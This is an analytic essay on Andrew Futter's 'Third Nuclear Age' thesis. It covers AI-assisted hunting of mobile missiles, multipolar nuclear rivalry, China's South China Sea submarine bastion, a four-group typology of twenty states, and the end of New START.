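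In his 2022 Hiroshima paper, *Deterrence, Disruptive Technology and Disarmament in the Third Nuclear Age*, Futter distinguished between emerging, new and disruptive technologies. An *emerging* technology is one that nobody has yet demonstrated, a *new* one has recently entered service, and a *disruptive* one could affect deterrence and stability, whatever its age. Cyber operations are therefore disruptive but not emerging, and a recently deployed weapon might be new without being disruptive.

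INSS's *Disruptive Technologies in Current and Future Warfare*, from the US National Defense University, uses the words differently. It treats emerging technology as one type of disruptive technology, so an unfinished invention counts as disruptive because of its potential. Futter's definition is more useful for judging risk because it leaves open whether the invention will work and, if it does, whether it will matter to deterrence.

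He then asks what a technology allows a state to do. Three missions worry him most:

- finding and destroying nuclear forces
- undermining the systems that leaders use to detect attacks and control their weapons
- stopping missiles before or after launch

AI could help with all of them, but also with many harmless tasks, so a treaty limiting "AI" would be far too broad. In the October 2021 lecture, Futter recommended controlling particular applications instead.

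Futter also rejects technological determinism, the idea that technology drives social change by itself. Governments decide what to build, what to use it for and whether to limit it. In *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Risks*, an article in the journal *Survival*, Futter (2022) calls the risks "real and growing" but argues that political measures can reduce them. He repeated the point about political decisions in *Mapping The Emerging Strategic Stability And Arms Control Landscape* in July 2022.

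This fits a little awkwardly with the Hiroshima paper's claim that technological innovation is "at the heart" of the move into a new age. The two are compatible if technology creates options and governments choose among them. But then the same sensors and missiles could lead to an arms race in one decade and a treaty in another, and we can't tell from the technology alone which age we are in. Futter accordingly includes great-power rivalry and changing norms alongside technology in his account.

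Futter's evidence about motives also needs care. He points out that Russia and China have explicitly linked their nuclear modernisation to American missile defences and accurate long-range weapons. But in a footnote about American programmes, he warns that the reasons officials give for buying weapons are not necessarily the causes, because domestic pressures matter too. The same is presumably true in Russia and China.

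### Tracking mobile missiles

The hunt for mobile missiles is a good test of Futter's approach. States that put nuclear missiles on trucks rely on an enemy not finding them, and AI might make them easier to find.

In his October 2021 lecture, *"Emerging" Technologies and Deterrence Stability in the 21st Century*, Futter quoted Paul Bracken's claim that the hunt was becoming "faster, cheaper, and better". Futter thought there was probably some truth in this, but that some of it was not really new. States have long used satellites to look for launch sites, but there are now more and better sensors, and computers can sort through the data faster.

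AI might make launchers easier to target by reducing false alarms. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among a million other large vehicles. Software recognises 95% of the launchers but mistakes one ordinary vehicle in 1,000 for a launcher. It flags 95 launchers and about 1,000 ordinary vehicles, so the list is useless for planning a strike. If better software cuts that error rate to one in 100,000, only about ten ordinary vehicles remain on the list, and roughly nine targets in ten are real.

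If the country builds 300 decoys, and the software mistakes them for launchers as often as it detects the real ones, the list of targets grows by 285 and only about one in four is real. Better AI might learn to recognise the decoys, but the country can also improve them.

The attacker also has to keep track of each launcher until a weapon arrives. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be up to 20 kilometres away after half an hour, somewhere in an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth every 90 to 120 minutes and do not pass over the same place each time, so constant surveillance requires many of them. Drones can stay over an area longer, but the other side may shoot them down or jam them.

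Few states could do all this over a large country. The United States is the most obvious candidate, with its satellites and long-range conventional weapons. It is much less exposed to the same threat, because its land-based nuclear missiles sit in silos and its submarines are very quiet. American officials may therefore find it hard to see why others are so alarmed.

Russia and China have vast areas in which to hide mobile launchers, and both have other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. An attacker who found every mobile launcher would still face retaliation from submarines. Futter thought that North Korea's missiles might be easier to locate and attack. The country is small and has far fewer weapons than Russia or China.

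For now, AI-assisted tracking looks most dangerous to states with small nuclear arsenals, the kind that dominated the Second Nuclear Age. Futter and Zala expected it to affect these states first and those with larger arsenals later, as the technology improved and spread. If they are right, the next serious scare over a disarming strike may well come in Korea, even though their theory is mainly about the great powers.

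### "Rupture talk"

Some of the sharpest doubts about emerging technology came from Futter's own team. Cameron Hunter, whose project profile lists critical theories of technology among his specialities, contributed "The rupture talk of 'emerging tech' versus nuclear deterrence" to RUSI's *The 2021 UK PONI Papers*. The historian Gabrielle Hecht had used "rupture-talk" for claims that nuclear technology marked a complete break with the past. Such claims can hide how much has stayed the same and be politically useful to the people who make them.

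Hunter did make some use of the idea of a new age. In December 2022 he published a chapter on "Bernard Brodie's strategic theory in the third nuclear age", which the project's website summarises. Hunter used *Strategy in the Missile Age*, a 1959 book by Brodie, one of the first theorists of nuclear deterrence, to discuss precision, sensors and interceptors. If a book that old is still a good guide to these subjects, the new age can't be a complete break with the past.

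Marina Favaro, who was not on the team, made a similar criticism in the European Leadership Network's *Emerging technologies and nuclear stability*. She wrote that people should be sceptical that emerging technology "constitutes a rupture in nuclear deterrence". She still used the term because policymakers use it, and researchers who want to influence them can't simply abandon it. Her solution was to treat the technologies separately and design different measures for each. Futter agrees that they differ, but still wants researchers to study them together.

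The criticism is awkward for Futter and Zala because they believe that nuclear ages begin with changes in how people think, which implies that experts who announce a revolution may help to cause one. A defence ministry can quote these experts' warnings when it asks for more of the weapons the experts want to restrain. In the 2026 roundtable, Herbert Lin, Michael Horowitz and Cameron Tracy examine how hype about emerging technology influences which weapons states test and deploy, long before any crisis.

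## A world of several nuclear powers and competing aims

By April 2022, in his Hiroshima paper, Futter was attributing the new age to a combination of technological change, rivalry among several great powers, and a dispute over norms, meaning shared expectations about who may have nuclear weapons and how states should manage them.

Futter thinks most Cold War inventions, such as the quiet missile submarine, made retaliation more secure, while new sensors and conventional missiles could make it less secure. This contrast is a little too simple. In the 1970s both superpowers put several accurate warheads on each missile, and American strategists worried a great deal that Soviet warheads could destroy their silos.

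Futter associates the First Nuclear Age with two powers, the Second with American dominance and the Third with four "poles": the United States, Russia, China and, to a slightly lesser extent, India. These four form six pairs, and Futter sees deterrence at work in all of them except India's relations with the United States and Russia, which are good. Tension in one pair can spread to another. If the United States deploys interceptors against North Korea, China may build more missiles, and India may respond to China.

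The changes in norms are harder to define. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, five states may keep nuclear weapons while promising to negotiate disarmament, and all other members agree not to have them in return for access to civil nuclear technology. Futter thinks this bargain is under strain. He points to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, and to growing demand for nuclear technology in poorer countries. He also suspects that the taboo on using nuclear weapons is weakening. But a weaker taboo would make nuclear war more likely, while a successful ban movement might make it less likely. The phrase "changing norms" covers both, so it is of little use in judging whether the risk of nuclear war is rising or falling.

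### The return of great-power politics

*The return of nuclear great power politics* (Futter and Zala, 2024) focuses on the rivalry between great powers. Futter and Zala use the term "nuclear great power politics" for any case where concern about nuclear weapons shapes how great powers treat one another. This includes arms control treaties as well as arms races and crises, so they avoid the word "competition".

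On this definition, nuclear great-power politics never really stopped, since the United States and Russia kept signing arms treaties, in 1993, 2002 and 2010. Futter and Zala more or less accept this, and call the old dynamics "dormant, not dead". The change was mostly that Western countries began to focus on them again.

American and Russian arsenals shrank in the 1990s, and officials began to worry about poorly guarded Soviet weapons and material. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, their concern turned to nuclear terrorism. Vice President Dick Cheney argued that if there was even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a bomb, the United States had to treat it as a certainty. Barack Obama later said that a terrorist nuclear weapon in an American city was at the top of his list of worries. Experts studied the subjects that attracted funding. Bracken remarked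 in 2012 that think tanks "have to fish where the fish are", which at the time meant terrorism and Afghanistan. Fear of nuclear terrorism faded as governments secured more nuclear material and no attack came.

Futter and Zala now see nuclear weapons influencing events in three regions. In Europe, Vladimir Putin has used nuclear threats to keep NATO from intervening directly in Ukraine. His conventional forces performed badly there, so Russia's claim to be a great power rests even more on its nuclear arsenal. The war also revived NATO's nuclear role. Before the war, there were strong calls to remove the American nuclear bombs stored in Europe, but Futter and Zala think the invasion has probably settled the question in favor of keeping them.

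India fits awkwardly among the four poles. Its main nuclear worry has traditionally been Pakistan, and it wants other states to accept it as a responsible nuclear power even though it never signed the NPT. It has largely succeeded, and can buy nuclear fuel abroad. Futter and Zala say there are "no real concerns" about a conventional war between India and China. That seems to understate the risk, given that 20 Indian soldiers died in a border clash with Chinese troops in June 2020. But if they are right, it is hard to see why India counts as a pole, except as a likely future one.

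More generally, it is unclear how much nuclear weapons achieve. Futter and Zala call them "a central currency of international politics". The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, judges that they probably confer political power, but not much, and mainly on states that are otherwise weak. North Korea used its programme to keep the United States negotiating on and off for more than 20 years, and got some energy aid but no broader political settlement. The two views are compatible if nuclear weapons influence what great powers fear more than what they gain, and Futter and Zala's most detailed example, from the South China Sea, is about fear.

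### Submarines in the South China Sea

China claims most of the South China Sea, and five other governments dispute parts of the claim. Over the past decade or so, China has turned reefs into islands with runways. The usual explanations are oil and gas, fish, nationalism, and a wish to make smaller neighbours defer. Futter and Zala find all of these plausible but too weak to justify the damage to China's reputation and the risk of war, especially as China could import the fuel and fish.

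They think the main reason is to protect China's missile submarines. China's land-based arsenal has been fairly small, and the United States has become better at threatening it, so submarines matter a great deal to China's second strike. Those based in the north have to leave through the Yellow Sea and the East China Sea, past South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, where American and allied forces are well placed to track them.

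The newer Longpo base, on the island of Hainan, opens onto the South China Sea, where China can create a *bastion*, an area of protected water in which submarines can hide while staying within range of American bases in Guam and Hawaii. To do this, China has to stop the United States from controlling the sea, though it doesn't have to control all of it itself. Airfields and garrisons on the reefs would help China keep the United States from gaining control.

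Futter and Zala's best evidence is that Chinese missile submarines in the area usually appear to travel with an escort of warships and aircraft. This shows that China wants to protect them, but not that it built the islands for that purpose. China's claim to the area is older than its missile submarines. The line on Chinese maps dates from the 1940s, and China seized the western Paracel Islands in 1974, before it had any such submarines. They could still explain why the building intensified after 2013. Ruling out the other motives one at a time doesn't work very well either, because fish, gas and national pride might together be enough to explain it.

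China has built more than 300 new missile silos since about 2021, which may make it possible to test why it wants the bastion. If the bastion is mainly insurance for a small land-based force, China should eventually become somewhat more willing to compromise at sea. If it doesn't, the other motives were probably stronger.

Futter and Zala also argue that the United States would insist on threatening China's missile submarines only if it rejected mutual vulnerability. But in a war over Taiwan, the American navy would hunt Chinese attack submarines to protect its ships, and it might destroy a missile submarine by mistake. This creates a risk of inadvertent escalation even if Washington fully accepts that China can retaliate.

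### Twenty countries in four groups

The 2024 article is still about great powers, a group that excludes most countries. In *The Global Third Nuclear Age*, Futter, Castelli and colleagues (2025) look at 20 countries, drawing on dozens of interviews and on sources in languages other than English. In the introduction, Futter and colleagues explain that they examined each country in terms of technology, geopolitics and norms, the three drivers in the Hiroshima paper.

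They sort the countries by "pathways to nuclear security", meaning roughly what each government thinks will keep it safe, and expect the four approaches to clash. The country chapters suggest these dividing lines.

| Group | Main approach | Members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activists and protestors | Change or reject the existing nuclear order | Austria, Kazakhstan, South Africa, Indonesia, Brazil |
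| Hedgers and balancers | Keep options open and balance against rivals | Iran, Germany, India, United Kingdom, China |
| Technological transformers | Rely on advanced non-nuclear weapons for more of their security | Japan, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Nuclear traditionalists | Keep nuclear weapons at the centre of security | United States, France, Russia, Pakistan, North Korea |

The nine nuclear-armed states fall into three groups, so having nuclear weapons does not determine which group a country belongs to. China and India, two of the four "poles", are not traditionalists.

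Austria is the clearest activist. In *Austria*, Futter and colleagues describe a government that rejects both nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. It cannot force anyone to disarm, so it tries to change how people talk about the weapons. Austrian diplomats present them as a source of insecurity and emphasise the harm they would do to civilians, so that other governments will judge them by the laws of war. Austria also funds campaign groups and works through the 2017 ban treaty. It risks relatively little by doing this, because it is neutral and has no nuclear ally to offend. Its rejection of nuclear energy is not typical of its group. Kazakhstan is the world's largest uranium producer, and Brazil and South Africa run nuclear power stations.

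Britain hedges by changing as little as possible. In *The United Kingdom*, Futter and colleagues write that it is replacing its "minimum" nuclear force, strengthening its alliances and looking for new forms of arms control. They find that it has not expanded the role of nuclear weapons. They call the 2021 increase in its warhead ceiling, from 225 to 260, marginal, though Britain had earlier planned to cut the ceiling to 180. Britain could just as well be classed as a traditionalist on this account, since it is renewing its arsenal and carrying on as before. In June 2025, a few months after the book came out, it announced that it would buy aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs and join NATO's nuclear mission.

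People also usually use "hedging" differently for Iran, to mean staying close to the ability to build a bomb without building one. Britain has had the bomb since 1952, so putting the two together makes the group look more coherent than it is.

South Korea, a technological transformer, has no nuclear weapons, but North Korea does. The South has responded with a "three-axis" system of conventional forces meant to destroy North Korean missiles before launch, intercept any that are launched, and retaliate, chiefly against the leadership. Futter and Zala worried about this combination of strike and defence in 2021, though South Korea's version is smaller and belongs to a non-nuclear state. The system requires excellent intelligence, and South Korea has to keep updating it as the North adds missiles. It may also encourage the North to fire early. A North Korean law of September 2022 provides for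 an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command.

South Korea can rely on conventional weapons partly because the United States promises to defend it with nuclear ones, but that promise now looks less certain. Petersson Ivre (2025), in *Strategic Stability and Nuclear Salience*, finds that both Japan and South Korea see American nuclear protection diminishing and are reconsidering what role nuclear weapons should play in their security. If South Korea built its own nuclear weapons, it would presumably become a traditionalist, and its advanced conventional weapons would have been a stage in that transition.

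### Is the United States a traditionalist?

The label is most surprising for the United States, which Futter and his co-authors grouped with North Korea in 2025. Four years earlier, Futter and Zala had treated the United States as the leader in strategic non-nuclear weapons and the one country that might restrain the race by stopping first.

In *The United States of America*, Futter and colleagues concede that the country could count as a technological transformer, especially in the past. They call it a traditionalist because it now faces two large nuclear-armed rivals, Russia and China, and so relies more on nuclear weapons to protect its own territory and its allies. They add that American nuclear weapons arguably allow allies to try non-nuclear solutions. South Korea can therefore be a transformer partly because the United States is a traditionalist.

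This is a reasonable defence if states are grouped by what their governments ultimately rely on, and Russia meets the same criterion. In *The Russian Federation*, Futter and colleagues note Russia's long effort to modernise its conventional forces but still find its approach "inherently nuclear". Russia needs nuclear weapons to deter NATO and to support its claim to great-power status, and its state company Rosatom gains influence by selling reactors abroad.

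Countries that share a label can still have different aims. The United States mostly wants to preserve the nuclear order, while Russia uses its arsenal both to preserve its position and to challenge the West. The label also hides the combination that made the United States so worrying in the 2021 article, which was a large nuclear arsenal and the best non-nuclear weapons. A country with only one of these would frighten Russia and China much less.

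Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in the month the book came out, has made it harder to classify the United States as a traditional nuclear power. The National Defense University expects the programme to challenge deterrence by retaliation without yet replacing it with deterrence by denial. Even if the programme never succeeds, spending hundreds of billions of dollars to try to escape mutual vulnerability departs from the traditional approach.

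In February 2025 the PIR Center, a Russian think tank that specialises in nuclear non-proliferation, made a similar complaint in *The Nuclear Article of Faith*. It found the method for defining the groups unclear and argued that American policy shifts too much with party politics to fit a single group, although it accepted that Washington had been traditionalist for the past decade. It also objected that the book does not make clear how a state could move from one group to another.

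The review is wrong in places. For example, it recommends case studies, although the book consists of 20 of them. Its best point is the one about movement. The American chapter partly answers it by describing a country that moved towards nuclear weapons when its nuclear-armed rivals grew stronger. If this holds generally, Japan and South Korea will also move towards nuclear weapons as North Korea and China build more of them. A classification that made such predictions would be much more useful than one that only sorts countries.

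### New START and Iran

Two events since the book came out have tested the wider concept. New START had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in early 2023, and nothing replaced the treaty when it ended in February 2026. Futter and Zala had already written of "the death of strategic arms control", and they were right about this.

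It is less clear that the treaty ended because there are now several great powers. Russia suspended it during the war in Ukraine, in a dispute with the West much like those of the early 1980s. China matters more to a successor treaty, because American officials increasingly want it to count Chinese weapons too.

Suppose China has 1,000 warheads, Russia insists on as many as the United States, and the United States wants as many as Russia and China combined. If Russia has 1,550, the United States wants 2,550. Russia then wants 2,550 as well, so the United States wants 3,550. No pair of numbers satisfies both governments as long as China has any warheads.

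Governments don't have to think this way. A government that only wants to be able to retaliate can stop building once it is confident that enough of its weapons would survive an attack, however many its rivals have. But Futter and Zala believe non-nuclear weapons are weakening that confidence, so the technological and geopolitical parts of the concept support each other here.

Iran fits the idea of a Third Nuclear Age less well. Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear facilities in June 2025, and attacked the country again in 2026. Washington used force over proliferation, the typical worry of the Second Nuclear Age, although great-power rivalry is supposed to outrank it in the Third. Futter and Zala wrote in 2024 that the prospect of new nuclear states had "fallen down a rung" in Western thinking. They also wrote that Washington could "no longer simply call the shots" on nuclear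 dangers and had to consider Moscow, Beijing and Delhi. Russia and China condemned the June 2025 attack but did not stop it.

Futter has always said that old dangers persist when a new age begins, and a defender of the concept could fairly point to this. But it is hard to know what evidence would count against the new ranking of dangers if a war over proliferation does not.

Rose reads the June attack differently, as perhaps the first of the crises that define his own version of the third age. He expects the next ones to involve terrorists or rogue states less than former friends of the United States that no longer trust its protection. Futter and Zala likewise conclude from the Cold War that fiercer rivalry between great powers leads more of the other states to want the bomb. This is a change from 2021, when they suspected that fewer new states would seek one.

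Other governments may conclude from the attacks on Iran that a nuclear programme invites attack, or that Iran's mistake was to stop short of a weapon, since nobody has bombed nuclear-armed North Korea. Futter and Zala had noted that Iran and North Korea drew lessons from the fates of Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, neither of whom had a nuclear weapon when Western forces helped to overthrow them.

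### The Oxford monograph

Futter's own book, *The Third Nuclear Age*, has a listed publication date of 24 December 2026 and will be free to read online. Oxford University Press describes a world that "has moved into a new, more dangerous, contested, and complex era". In 2021 Futter and Zala had placed it only on the cusp of one. The six main chapters are:

- "Whose nuclear age is it anyway?"
- "Swords, shields, and the security dilemma"
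- "Rethinking the unthinkable"
- "To great power competition and beyond ..."
- "Taming Einstein's monsters"
- "Atoms and the Anthropocene: The nuclear-climate-development nexus"

The first title suggests that Futter will return to the charge of Western bias. The second refers to how one country's defences can make another feel less safe, the main subject of the 2021 article.

The last chapter gives prominence to nuclear energy, climate change and economic development. The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the period in which human activity has come to dominate the Earth's environment. The publisher mentions growing demand for nuclear technology to meet climate, development and scientific needs. In Futter's earlier work, the Hiroshima paper mentioned demand for nuclear energy in the Global South, and the chapter on Russia counted reactor sales as a source of national power.

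Civil nuclear energy and weapons are linked. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and a country that buys a reactor may depend on the seller for decades. But many countries want reactors simply because they need electricity, and a power station in a country with no enrichment plant and no interest in a bomb has little to do with deterrence.
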